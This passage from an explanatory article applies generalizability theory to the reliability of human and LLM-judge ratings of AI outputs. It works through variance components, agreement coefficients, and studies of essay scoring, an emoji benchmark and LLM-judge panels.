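# Measuring the Reliability of Human Judgments of Long-Horizon AI Outputs

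## Reliability and generalizability theory

AI systems now write research reports, change the code of large software projects and draft documents that used to take a professional most of a week. Work like this is a long-horizon output, meaning that it would take a skilled person hours or days to produce and is also slow to check. It rarely comes with an answer key, so people who want to know how good it is ask experts or a language model (an LLM judge) to read and score it. Companies use the scores to choose between systems, and developers use them to train new models.

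Suppose two experts read the same forty-page AI report on a drug's side effects, and one gives it 8 out of 10 while the other gives it 5. The second expert may be harsher and might have scored any report three points lower, a tendency known as rater severity. The experts may weigh flaws differently, and this report happens to be weak on sourcing, which matters much more to one of them. The difference may come from the task, if the topic lies outside the first expert's field. Or one expert may have read the summary and conclusions while the other checked the references in a chapter that contained most of the errors. Two scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and a single score would not reveal the disagreement.

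The remedy for unreliable ratings depends on the cause. An analyst can subtract a rater's severity once that rater has scored enough reports. Differences in taste require more raters, unfamiliar topics require more tasks, and raters who read only parts of a report need to read more of it. Generalizability theory is a statistical method for separating these causes. It divides the variance in ratings into portions for each source and each combination of sources, then uses those portions to predict how dependable a score would be with different numbers of raters and tasks. Educational researchers developed it for essay exams and practical tests, where the same problems arise on a smaller scale.

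### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if its scores would come out the same when someone ran it again with other raters and other tasks of the same kind. It is valid if the scores measure the quality people care about. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates the difference with a thermometer. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but wrong, and one that jumps about at random cannot be right in any useful sense. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient.

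Random error differs from rater to rater, so it averages out as more people rate the same output. Averaging does not remove shared error, which is a mistake that most raters make. If nearly every expert is slightly too impressed by confident prose and a long reference list, the experts will agree with one another, and their agreement will look like evidence of quality.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs*, shows how this can happen, using invented data so that the truth is known. The data imitate the scores, from 0 to 5, that three human raters and three LLM judges give to 120 short written requests by learners of English. Kishore made the LLM scores rise more with text length than the human scores do. The pooled LLM scores still had a reliability of .93 and correlated .88 with the average human score, because a bias shared by all the LLM judges counts as signal. Only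 a separate regression of the gap between LLM and human scores on text length revealed the flaw. The formulas below do not protect against this, so agreement among raters may reflect a shared bias.

### Objects, facets and designs

Classical test theory, the older account of measurement error, writes an observed score as a true score plus error, X = T + E. The single error term combines all sources of error, such as a harsh rater, an unlucky choice of essay question or a bad night's sleep. Generalizability theory separates these sources. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, count a 1963 article by Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser as the first on the theory. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) worked out the case of two simultaneous sources of error and proposed using the estimated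 variances to design an efficient procedure. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers associate the theory's beginning with the monograph that the three published with Nanda in 1972, though its origins could be traced back to the 1920s.

In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is the thing whose differences the ratings are meant to show. In a school exam it is the student; with AI it may be a single report or the system that wrote many reports. A facet is a source of variation in the measuring conditions, such as raters, tasks, occasions or passages read. The investigator must also say which conditions would be acceptable. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, imagines one investigator who accepts college instructors with doctorates in English as essay raters, and another who has high-school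 teachers in mind. Either choice can be reasonable, but a result for the college instructors may be of little use to someone who cares about the teachers. Likewise, if pharmacologists score an AI report on drug safety that hospital managers will use, their scores may be of little use for judging how the managers would rate it.

An object's universe score is the average score it would get over all acceptable conditions, which here means every admissible rater reading its work on every admissible task. It replaces the "true score". The universe score is only the average opinion of a defined population of raters, so it includes any error they share.

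In a crossed design every rater rates every output, while in a nested design each rater rates only some of them. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives an example of each. The crossed example is a clinical exam in which the same two experts rated every student at all five stations. The nested example is a study of writing tasks for the TOEFL English test in which different raters scored each combination of examinee and task. Nesting saves a great deal of labour when the outputs are long, but if one rater scores only report A and another scores only report B, a gap between the two scores may come from the raters rather than the reports.

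The worst case is a facet with only one condition, which NCME calls "the problem of one". If one person reads everything, no calculation can show how much another person would have differed. The missing facet still biases the reliability figure by an unknown amount.

A generalizability (G) study collects ratings and estimates how much variance comes from each source. A decision (D) study then uses those estimates to compute the reliability of designs that nobody has run yet. Brennan's module recommends a crossed G study with many conditions for each facet, because crossed results can predict nested designs but not vice versa.

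### The seven components

Take the fullest simple case. Several systems attempt the same tasks, and every rater scores every output, where an output is what one system produced on one task. Write s for the system, t for the task and r for the rater. Each score is then an overall mean plus seven effects:

Xₛₜᵣ = μ + νₛ + νₜ + νᵣ + νₛₜ + νₛᵣ + νₜᵣ + νₛₜᵣ

The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of a single score:

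σ²(X) = σ²(s) + σ²(t) + σ²(r) + σ²(st) + σ²(sr) + σ²(tr) + σ²(str)

| Variance component | What makes it large |
|---|---|
| σ²(s), system | Some systems do better work on average than others |
| σ²(t), task | Some tasks draw higher scores from everyone |
| σ²(r), rater | Some raters are more severe than others |
| σ²(st), system by task | Systems are good at different tasks |
| σ²(sr), system by rater | Raters disagree about which systems are better |
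| σ²(tr), task by rater | A rater is harsh on some tasks and lenient on others |
| σ²(str), residual | A rater's reaction to one particular output, plus everything not recorded |

If nobody recorded which passages each rater read, most of the effect of reading different passages ends up in the last line. A design that treats passages as a separate facet would estimate that effect as its own component. Similarly, an AI system asked twice for the same report will usually write two different ones. If the study keeps only one of them, σ²(st) also includes the variation between reports that the same system writes for the same task.

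System averages in a sample differ partly because the systems differ and partly because interactions and noise have not fully averaged out. Analysts subtract the second part to estimate the component for systems. Brennan's module has an exercise with 100 people, 5 essay questions and 6 raters. The analysis of variance gives mean squares (a standard measure of spread) of 6.20 for people, 1.60 for people by question, .26 for people by rater and .16 for the residual. The component for people is (6.20 − 1.60 − .26 + .16) / (5 × 6) = .15. Estimates are sometimes slightly negative by chance, and analysts set those to zero. Modern software gets the same values by fitting a mixed model, which also works when some ratings are missing.

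These estimates can be very rough. In Kishore's simulation, the severity component for the three LLM judges was estimated at .077, with a 95% interval from .020 to 4.136. Three raters are too few to show how much raters in general vary in severity, and many expert panels are no larger.

One reading per rater cannot separate a stable reaction to an output from momentary noise, so the same rater has to score the same output twice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had each LLM judge score everything three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because an intermediate server was returning stored answers, which made the noise appear to be zero. Human raters have a similar problem, because an expert who rereads a long report a week later remembers the first score.

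### Two kinds of error and two coefficients

A D study averages scores over nₜ tasks and nᵣ raters. This divides the variance components that involve tasks but not raters by nₜ, those that involve raters but not tasks by nᵣ, and those that involve both by nₜnᵣ. Which components count as error depends on how the scores will be used.

If the purpose is to rank systems, a severe rater does no harm in a crossed design, because severity lowers every system alike. Only the components that can change the order matter. Their sum is the relative error variance:

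σ²(δ) = σ²(st)/nₜ + σ²(sr)/nᵣ + σ²(str)/(nₜnᵣ)

If the purpose is to decide whether a system reaches some fixed standard, say an average of 7 out of 10 before a hospital will use it, then severity and task difficulty matter as well. A system could fail because it drew hard tasks and a harsh reader. The absolute error variance includes them:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/nₜ + σ²(r)/nᵣ + σ²(tr)/(nₜnᵣ)

Each kind of error has its coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is for rankings, and the dependability coefficient is for levels:

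Eρ² = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(Δ)]

The generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) and the dependability coefficient (Φ) both range from 0 to 1, and Φ is never larger than Eρ². Eρ² is roughly the correlation expected between two complete repetitions of the study, each with new tasks and new raters. Researchers often treat .80 as the minimum acceptable value, but this is only a convention. The square root of the relative or absolute error variance is a standard error in the units of the rating scale, which is often more useful than either coefficient for judging a single system.

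The formula for relative error divides the system-by-rater term by the number of raters alone, so adding tasks does not reduce that term.

### Five science tasks and three raters

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) uses a real example, a voluntary science assessment in California in 1989–90. Students moved between five stations, spending about fifteen minutes at each. At one they worked out which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested lake water to find out why the fish were dying. Three raters scored all the written answers from 0 to 4, using a rubric that teams of teachers had written. The student is the object of measurement here, so s can stand for student in the formulas, which otherwise stay the same.

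| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Student (s) | .298 |
| Task (t) | .092 |
| Rater (r) | .003 |
| Student by task (st) | .493 |
| Student by rater (sr) | .000 |
| Task by rater (tr) | .002 |
| Residual (str) | .148 |

The raters add little variance because they were about equally severe and ranked the students in the same order. The largest component is the interaction between student and task (.493), meaning that a student who did well with the rocks could do badly with the leaves. This interaction makes up nearly half the variance of a single score, and real differences between students make up less than a third.

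With the actual design of five tasks and three raters, relative error is .493/5 + .000/3 + .148/15 = .108, and the generalizability coefficient is .298/(.298 + .108) = .73. With ten tasks and one rater, relative error falls to .493/10 + .000/1 + .148/10 = .064, and the coefficient rises to .298/(.298 + .064) = .82. The dependability coefficients are .70 and .80. The second design also needs only ten readings per student instead of fifteen.

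Hiring more raters for the original five tasks would have barely improved reliability. By the same formula, even an infinite number of raters would bring the coefficient only to .75 (the calculation is not Brennan's). Brennan concludes that one rater might be enough and that nine tasks would be needed to pass .80. Individual scores would still be imprecise, since a 95% interval one point wide on the five-level scale requires twelve tasks with a single rater.

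Making the tasks more alike would shrink σ²(st), the variance that arises when students rank differently on different tasks, but the score would then measure a narrower skill. Five variations on the lake-water test, for example, would give a very reliable score for testing lake water. Brennan calls this the reliability-validity paradox and advises against narrowing the tasks to raise reliability. A benchmark of AI research reports would have the same weakness if every task asked for a market survey in the same format.

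Reliability also depends on how far the investigator wants to generalize. Brennan's 1992 module describes a hypothetical writing test in which three prompts and two raters give a coefficient of .74. If the investigator treats the prompts as fixed, meaning that every future version of the test will use exactly those three, then differences in how students handle them no longer count as error. The same data then give a coefficient of .88, but for a narrower claim. If the investigator generalizes over prompts again but gives each prompt its own pair of raters, the coefficient is .76, slightly higher than .74 because six raters now contribute to each student's score instead of two. A reported reliability of .8 is therefore nearly meaningless unless the reader knows which facets, such as prompts or raters, it generalizes over.

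### A single output or the system behind it

In most uses of the theory the object of measurement is a person, but Brennan's module notes that it can also be a group, such as a school class, with the pupils treated as one more source of error. AI evaluators have to make the same choice. An editor deciding whether to rely on one report needs a reliable score for that report, while a company choosing a supplier needs one for the system, and each report is only a sample of what the system does.

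The system-by-task component, σ²(st), counts as signal when comparing outputs and as error when comparing systems. If the aim is to choose the best of three outputs for the same task, an output may be good because its system is good or because the task happened to suit that system. Both make the output better, so the signal is σ²(s) + σ²(st), and the error is [σ²(sr) + σ²(str)]/nᵣ.

In the California data, a reliably scored output can still be poor evidence about its author. The following coefficients apply Brennan's formulas to his variance components but are not in his article. One rater's score for one piece of work has a coefficient of (.298 + .493)/(.298 + .493 + .148) = .84 as a measure of that work, but only .298/(.298 + .493 + .148) = .32 as a measure of the student who did it. Adding two more raters raises the first coefficient to .94 and the second only to .35.

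Most studies that apply the theory to AI have so far assessed the quality of labels for single items. Anand instead treats the system as the object of measurement, and criticizes earlier applications for assessing annotation quality when the field needed to know whether a benchmark could distinguish between systems. Those studies concern LLM judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also covers automated scoring, and treats prompt wording, sampling temperature and the choice of judge as facets, whereas researchers usually fix them without comment. The same reasoning applies to human readers of long outputs, though there are fewer ratings to analyze.

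When different people read different outputs, their differences in severity no longer cancel. If a harsh reader scores report A and a lenient one scores report B, the difference in severity becomes part of the difference between the reports' scores. σ²(r) and σ²(tr) therefore count as error even when the only aim is to rank the reports.

### Agreement, kappa and the Spearman–Brown formula

Published studies of AI outputs seldom report variance components. They report agreement, usually in one of a few forms, and it helps to know how each relates to the generalizability coefficient.

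Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Imagine two raters who each pass 90% of all outputs. If they decided by lottery, they would still agree on 82% of them (.9 × .9 + .1 × .1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

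If the two raters agree on 90% of outputs and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (.90 − .82)/(1 − .82) = .44. The same ratings therefore look excellent when reported as percent agreement but not when reported as kappa.

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements by their distance on the scale, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the version with squared distances estimates the intraclass correlation. That correlation is the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs, so it is the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) for a study whose only facet is raters. Fleiss's kappa extends kappa to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and different kinds of scale. Cronbach's alpha, often used for questionnaires, equals Eρ² when one facet is crossed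 with the object of measurement.

All of these consider only a single facet, so they don't show the error from anything else that varied or could have varied. In Kishore's simulation, one LLM judge scored the same texts five times with the same instructions, and Krippendorff's alpha was between .91 and .94. When Kishore also counted the choice of judge and the wording of the instructions as sources of error, the coefficient for a single score was .74. The data are artificial, so the size of the drop means little, but the reason for it is general. Repeated runs share the judge's quirks, so the quirks are counted as signal rather than error.

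Inter-rater correlations for human readers are high for a similar reason. When two people mark the same essay question, the correlation between their marks treats that question as fixed. In the California figures, this accounts for the whole difference between .84 and .32. Brennan judges that such correlations are almost always too large as estimates of how well the marks would generalize to other tasks.

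Measured agreement can rise or fall without any change in how carefully raters work. Many scoring programmes bring in a third rater when the first two differ by more than a point. The final pair of scores then almost never differs by more than a point, and Brennan warns that this process helps only if it does not distort what the scores are supposed to measure. Agreement can also look low because every coefficient here has real differences between the outputs in its numerator. If all the outputs are about equally good, the coefficient will be low even when the raters make only small errors. A low kappa among experts comparing three excellent systems may therefore result as much from the similarity of the systems as from the experts' errors. Brennan advises always reporting the variance components, and reporting error variances alongside the coefficients.

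The oldest tool for planning is the Spearman–Brown formula. If one measurement has reliability ρ, the average of K equivalent measurements has reliability

ρ(K) = Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If two raters' scores correlate at .50, the reliability of a single rater is .50, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of four such raters as 4 × .50/(1 + 3 × .50) = .80. With only one facet, a D study gives the same result, so the formula is the right tool for deciding how many people should read one particular report.

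With two facets, the Spearman–Brown formula overestimates the reliability gained by increasing only one of them if the other contributes any error of its own. Brennan's hypothetical writing test had a coefficient of .74 with three prompts and two raters. If the prompts are doubled to six, Spearman–Brown predicts .85, but the D study gives .25/(.25 + .055) = .82. The formula assumes that doubling the test halves all the error, but part of the error comes from the two raters' own preferences among students, which adding prompts does not reduce. The gap is small here because the raters differed little, but it would be large with raters who disagreed strongly about which work is better.

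### Language exams and trained examiners

Written exams are the closest well-studied analogue to AI reports. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) compared human and LLM scoring of essays by 30 American college students of Mandarin. Each student wrote two stories based on sets of pictures and two replies to emails, all tasks from the Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese exam, with fifteen minutes for each. Two experienced AP examiners and seven LLMs scored all 120 essays from 0 to 6. The LLMs, which included ChatGPT-3.5, o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first received the official rubric and sample answers.

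With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient for the average over all four essays was .81 for the human examiners and .71 for the LLM judges. For stories alone it was .755 with human raters and .646 with LLM judges, and for emails alone it was .719 and .514. All seven models are now well behind the best available, so the gap is weak evidence of how current LLM judges would perform. The LLM judges differed less in severity than the two humans did, but they disagreed far more about which student had written the better essay. Comparing only the judges' average marks would therefore have favored the LLM panel, even though its scores were less reliable.

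The study also shows that inter-rater correlation does not account for variation between tasks. For one human rater and one email task, the coefficient was .850 with the task held fixed, which is the usual inter-rater figure, and .535 with the task treated as a random draw from many possible emails. For stories, the two figures were .750 and .566. The emails therefore had the higher inter-rater correlation, but a result from one email task would generalize slightly less well to other tasks than a result from one story task.

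Both human raters read every essay, so differences in their severity did not affect the rankings. If a different examiner had rated each email reply, the .850 coefficient would have dropped to about .77, even with professional raters. That figure is calculated from the study's variance components and does not appear in the study. All the components are uncertain, especially those for raters, because the study had only two human raters and 30 students.

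Exams like this are a favourable case for human judgment. The pieces are short enough for every rater to read in full, every student answers the same questions, and the examiners work from an official rubric. Their two sets of marks stay close. Brennan likewise credits the tiny rater components in the California data to well-defined rubrics and well-trained raters, and he does not regard such results as inevitable. Starch and Elliott's 1912 and 1913 studies of high-school English and mathematics grading, which involved no trained raters or agreed rubric, found that grades for written work ranged widely. In more recent portfolio assessments, agreement between raters also tends to be low when students choose their own tasks or hand in unique products.

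A long AI report resembles the portfolio more than the fifteen-minute essay. It may be the only one of its kind, its readers may have no shared rubric, and few of them will check every page. The exam literature's advice is to spend money on more tasks and use only one or two raters. That advice depends on rater variance components being close to zero, which in the exams required rubrics and training. Anyone applying it to experts who read long AI outputs has to measure those components first.

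## Eight systems and three raters: when more outputs cannot replace more raters

The exams needed only one or two raters because trained examiners ranked the students in nearly the same order. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) study a case where raters did not. They re-examined one of their own benchmarks, in which eight language models summed up the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's emojis for 290 Bangla sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 290 × 8 × 3 = 6,960 ratings with none missing.

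Each rater gave 2,320 scores, which is feasible when an output takes seconds to read. If each output were a report that took an hour to check, the same design would take each rater more than a year of full-time work. Short outputs make full crossing practical, and full crossing lets an analyst separate the system-by-rater interaction from noise. The algebra below applies unchanged to long reports, but the numbers don't, because three people's reactions to emojis are no guide to how much experts disagree about forty-page documents.

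Gemma-3-27B had the best average score, 3.667, and Grok-4-Fast had the worst, 3.325. Sadab and Sakhawat originally interpreted these averages as a ranking in which smaller models beat larger ones.

### Two tests of the same averages

Whether a spread of .34 points means anything depends on how much the averages would vary if the systems were equally good. The analysis of variance gives these mean squares:

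| Source | Mean square |
|---|---|
| System | 11.85 |
| Rater | 1345.16 |
| System by rater | 20.25 |
| Residual | .64 |

An F test divides the mean square for systems by an error term, a mean square representing the variation expected if the systems did not differ. With the residual as the error term, F is 18.62 and the differences between systems are highly significant. With the system-by-rater interaction as the error term, F is .59 and p is .76, which is no evidence of a difference. Pairwise comparisons show the same pattern. A conventional test over sentences finds 19 of the 28 pairs significantly different, while a test that treats the rater as the unit of replication finds none.

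The formulas in Brennan's module explain the contradiction. With 290 sentences (t) and three raters, the expected mean square for systems is

σ²(str) + 3σ²(st) + 290σ²(sr) + 870σ²(s)

If the raters prefer different systems, the third term makes the expected mean square for systems large even when σ²(s) is zero. A test against the residual then counts the raters' disagreement as a difference between systems. The expected mean square for the system-by-rater interaction is σ²(str) + 290σ²(sr), so dividing by it removes the disagreement and leaves little besides the system term.

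The test against the residual addresses only whether these same three people, given more sentences, would still prefer the same systems on average. They probably would. If nobody else's opinion matters, the raters are fixed, just as the prompts in an exam can be, and the 19 significant differences stand. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats LLM judges as fixed because researchers usually pick a judge on purpose and don't want to generalize to a population of judges. A company could treat its own three specialists the same way if they will be the only users of a system.

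A public leaderboard is meant to show more than that. Its readers want to know which system other Bangla speakers would prefer, so the raters are treated as random, as a sample from a larger population, and the interaction is the right error term. This choice depends on the claim being made, not on how the raters were recruited. These three raters were all university-educated and close in age, so they can stand in for only a narrow population.

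The mistake is common in studies with human raters. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated evaluations where all systems were equally good but raters differed in how harsh they were and which system they preferred. Standard tests that ignored the raters produced up to eight times as many false positives as they should have.

### Whose favourite wins

The three raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Sadab and Sakhawat stress that differences in rater severity account for 22.1% of the total sum of squares, and differences between systems for only 0.7%. Severity doesn't affect the ranking, however, because every rater scored every system and the differences cancel out. The interaction between raters and systems makes the ranking less reliable, although it accounts for only about 2% of the total (calculated here from the mean squares).

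Dropping one rater at a time shows its effect:

| Panel | Top system | Rank of Claude-3-Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters | Gemma-3-27B | 3 |
| Without the first | Claude-3-Haiku | 1 |
| Without the second | Gemma-3-27B | 4 |
| Without the third | Mistral-Large | 8 |

The winner changes in two cases out of three (the paper's abstract says it changes every time), and Claude-3-Haiku goes from first to last. All three raters agreed on which system was better for only 5 of the 28 pairs. Three people ranking the systems at random would agree on 7 pairs on average.

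Much of the disagreement is about length. The systems averaged between 2.58 and 4.95 emojis per sentence, and that average accounts for 78.7% of the variance between their scores. Each extra emoji was associated with about .16 more points, so the gap between first and last place corresponds to slightly more than two emojis. But one rater gave an extra .329 points per emoji, another gave .085, and the third showed no significant preference. If those slopes hold across systems, they explain roughly half of the system-by-rater interaction, according to a rough calculation from the published slopes and emoji counts.

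Sadab and Sakhawat also compared systems only on sentences where both had used the same number of emojis, which gave 2,599 comparisons. Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first and Grok-4-Fast from last to fourth. The correlation between the old and new orderings was .12, so they are unrelated, although the paper describes the change as a reversal of the leaderboard. Gemini and Grok both used few emojis, so they were probably compared with each other far more often than with Gemma, and win rates against different opponents are hard to compare. A preference for more emojis is also not clearly a bias, since four emojis may capture a mixed emotion better than two. Still, the analysis shows that the panel's average depended heavily on one person's liking for long answers.

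### Why more sentences do not help

Adding sentences shrinks two of the three terms in the relative error variance, σ²(st)/nₜ and σ²(str)/(nₜnᵣ), towards zero. The remaining term, σ²(sr)/nᵣ, stays where it was, because a rater who likes long answers will like them on the thousandth sentence too. The coefficient therefore levels off at

σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sr)/nᵣ]

A coefficient of .80 requires at least 4σ²(sr)/σ²(s) raters, however many outputs they read. Psychologists face the same limit when participants respond to a set of stimuli, such as words or photographs. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a maximum, which depends on the sample of stimuli and may be low.

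In the emoji study σ²(sr) is (20.25 − .64)/290 = .068. Sadab and Sakhawat report a coefficient of .336 for their design, and calculate that 27 raters would raise it to .80 and 70 raters to .90. These figures require a positive value for σ²(s), and the paper's own mean squares do not give one. The usual estimate, worked out as in Brennan's essay exercise, is

[11.85 − MS(st) − 20.25 + .64] / 870

The paper does not report the system-by-sentence mean square, MS(st), but a mean square cannot be negative, so the estimate is at most −.009. By convention, negative estimates are set to zero, which makes the coefficient zero too.

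Comparing variances helps explain the negative result. If all eight systems were equally good, the raters' different tastes and the remaining noise would still give the systems' averages a variance of about .024. The actual variance is .014, less than we would expect from noise alone, which leaves no variance to attribute to the systems. Using the raw variance of the eight averages (.0119, dividing by eight rather than seven) as σ²(s) exactly reproduces the published figures of .336, 27 and 70. The paper seems not to have subtracted the noise, which makes its D study too optimistic.

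That does not prove that the systems are equal. With three raters, the 95% interval for the existing design's coefficient, based on the F ratio, runs from 0 to about .63. Eight raters would be enough to reach .80 if the true value were at the upper end, but no number would be enough if it were 0. The study therefore cannot establish how many raters the benchmark needs. Its claim that three raters can never reach .80 by reading more sentences holds across the whole interval. (The re-estimates in these three paragraphs are not in the paper.)

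### The smallest difference a study can detect

The coefficient is a poor guide when σ²(s) is so uncertain. Anand recommends the minimum detectable difference instead, which is the gap between two systems' averages that would just reach statistical significance:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

Here σ²(δ) is the relative error variance, and the factor of 2 accounts for the error in both systems' averages. The formula leaves out σ²(s), which is usually the hardest component to estimate because its estimate depends on the number of systems. In Anand's data, the interval around the minimum detectable difference was about 7% either way, while the uncertainty in σ²(s) was larger than σ²(s) itself. The term "minimum detectable difference" is a little misleading, because a true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time.

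For the emoji study, the formula gives a minimum difference of .43 points if the raters are treated as random, which is larger than the .34 gap between the best and worst systems. Treating the raters as fixed lowers the minimum to about .09 points, and 19 of the 28 pairs differ by more than that, which matches the conventional test. The .43 is imprecise because it depends on an interaction estimated from three raters, and its 95% interval runs from about .31 to .67.

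With three raters, an unlimited supply of sentences would lower the minimum detectable difference only from .43 to .42. Having 29 raters score 30 sentences each would lower it to about .21 with the same total of 6,960 ratings. The paper reports neither the minimum detectable differences nor this comparison.

### Nine LLM judges

Three raters are too few to estimate an interaction well, but LLM judges are cheap enough for much larger crossed designs. Anand collected 350,000 scores from nine LLM judges, who rated answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three chatbot benchmarks (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard) and from a set that Anand had selected because systems' answers to it differed in quality.

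With one judge, the coefficient levels off at σ²(s)/[σ²(s) + σ²(sr)]. Anand calls this the ceiling, and estimates it for two groups of judges:

| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .600 | .798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .706 | .829 |
| Anand's selected set | .746 | .929 |
| Arena-Hard | .792 | .918 |

The larger group of judges includes a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. Excluding these three, with the answers unchanged, raises three of the four ceilings above .80. On MT-Bench with 30 questions, it cuts the number of judges needed to reach .80 from 25 to 5. The ceiling also depends on which systems are compared. Among ten current frontier models, real differences between systems made up only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, so a ceiling estimated from a mixture of old and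 new models is too high for comparing the leading ones.

Small published improvements look doubtful by this standard. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference was .63 points on 30 MT-Bench questions and still .54 on the full 80. Anand found 17 published papers claiming an improvement on MT-Bench. The median improvement was .17 points on the same scale, and all 17 were below .54. However, these minimums come from the nine-judge panel and a generic rubric. When Anand switched to MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched data rose from .623 to .798, and the number of judges needed to reach .80 fell from 18 to 3.

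Changing the question raised the ceiling even more, to .986, with an interval from .934 to 1.000. In this smaller experiment, four judges said whether each system's answer or one from a fixed model was better. Only 11 systems had complete data, and some were old and easy to beat, but without the oldest models the ceiling was still at least .954. One likely reason for the increase is that raters who agree on the order of the systems can still use a numerical scale differently. If one judge spreads scores from 1 to 5 and another from 3 to 4, the difference counts as system-by-rater interaction. Asking judges to choose between two answers removes that difference.

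Pairwise comparison introduced a new error from the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the gap was 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so an evaluation that always shows the new system first could produce a typical improvement from order alone. Showing each pair in both orders balances the effect but doubles the number of judgments, which is trivial for an LLM judge but not for an expert who has to read two long reports.

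### From LLM judges to human raters

The ceiling applies to human raters too, because its derivation assumes nothing about the kind of rater, but its height for them has to be measured. Anand reanalysed human ratings of machine-written summaries and divided the system-by-rater variance by the variance between systems. The ratio was .34 for experts and .67 for crowd workers, compared with .07 to .13 for LLM judges. The human ratios imply ceilings of about .75 for one expert and .60 for one crowd worker. In the emoji study, the ratio is 5.7 even with the inflated figure for σ²(s). The ratio for human raters can therefore differ by an order of magnitude between tasks, so there is no typical value to use when planning a study of long reports.

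Greater consistency on the summaries is not a reason to prefer LLM judges. Using nine judges and fifty articles instead of one judge and ten articles raised the coefficient from .711 to .959, but the judges still identified the experts' top three systems little more often than chance.

Larger panels can rank systems dependably even when individual raters agree poorly. Steen and Markert had 60 crowd workers judge summaries from five sources, with each person reading only 25. Agreement on single summaries was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between .18 and .43. Yet when they split the data into halves that shared neither raters nor documents, the sources' average scores in the two halves correlated between .91 and .98. They used 1,500 judgments for each combination of quality and method, less than a quarter of the emoji study's total. The summarizers also differed more in quality than the emoji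 systems did, so the number of raters only partly explains the dependable rankings.

Even a large panel measures only the average opinion of the people on it. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in conversation. One model had a 95.6% probability of ranking first overall, but models' ranks shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups. A Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons under 35, but tenth among Britons over 54. Adding participants would make the estimates of these differences more precise but would not make the differences smaller.

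The benefit of pairwise comparison looks much weaker for people. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to mark errors in one translation at a time, and then to say which of two translations was better. Krippendorff's alpha rose only from .218 to .238 for Chinese to English and from .235 to .240 for English to German. It rose more, to .251 and .359, when translators marked errors in two translations side by side. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, experts' correlations with the group consensus ranged from .714 to .870 for scores and from .777 to .923 for pairwise choices. Steen and Markert found that ranking summaries doubled agreement on coherence but lowered it on repetition, where most summaries had no faults and raters had to order them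 anyway. These figures measure overall agreement, not the system-by-rater component, so they do not rule out a large gain in the ceiling, but they give little reason to expect one.

People may also be less sensitive to order. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual model outputs, repeated a tenth of its pairwise comparisons with the two answers swapped. Human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, and so did the LLM judge, which suggests that the bias Anand measured varies between judges and tasks. The texts in all of these comparisons were short enough to read in one sitting. Order could matter more when an expert finishes one forty-page report before opening another, because they have to compare the second with their memory of the first.

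## Machine summaries: correcting for harsh and lenient raters

Rater severity did not affect the emoji ranking, because all three raters scored every system. With longer outputs, evaluators can often get only one rating for each, and a system may get a low average because harsh raters happened to read its work. Statistical models from educational testing estimate each rater's severity and remove it from the scores. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied one of these models to ratings that OpenAI collected in 2020 for machine-written news summaries.

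The ratings come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020). They trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a rater would prefer, then used its scores to train the summarizer. To test whether the summarizer also worked on news, they had raters score summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The systems are obsolete, but the data are public and identify the rater who gave each score.

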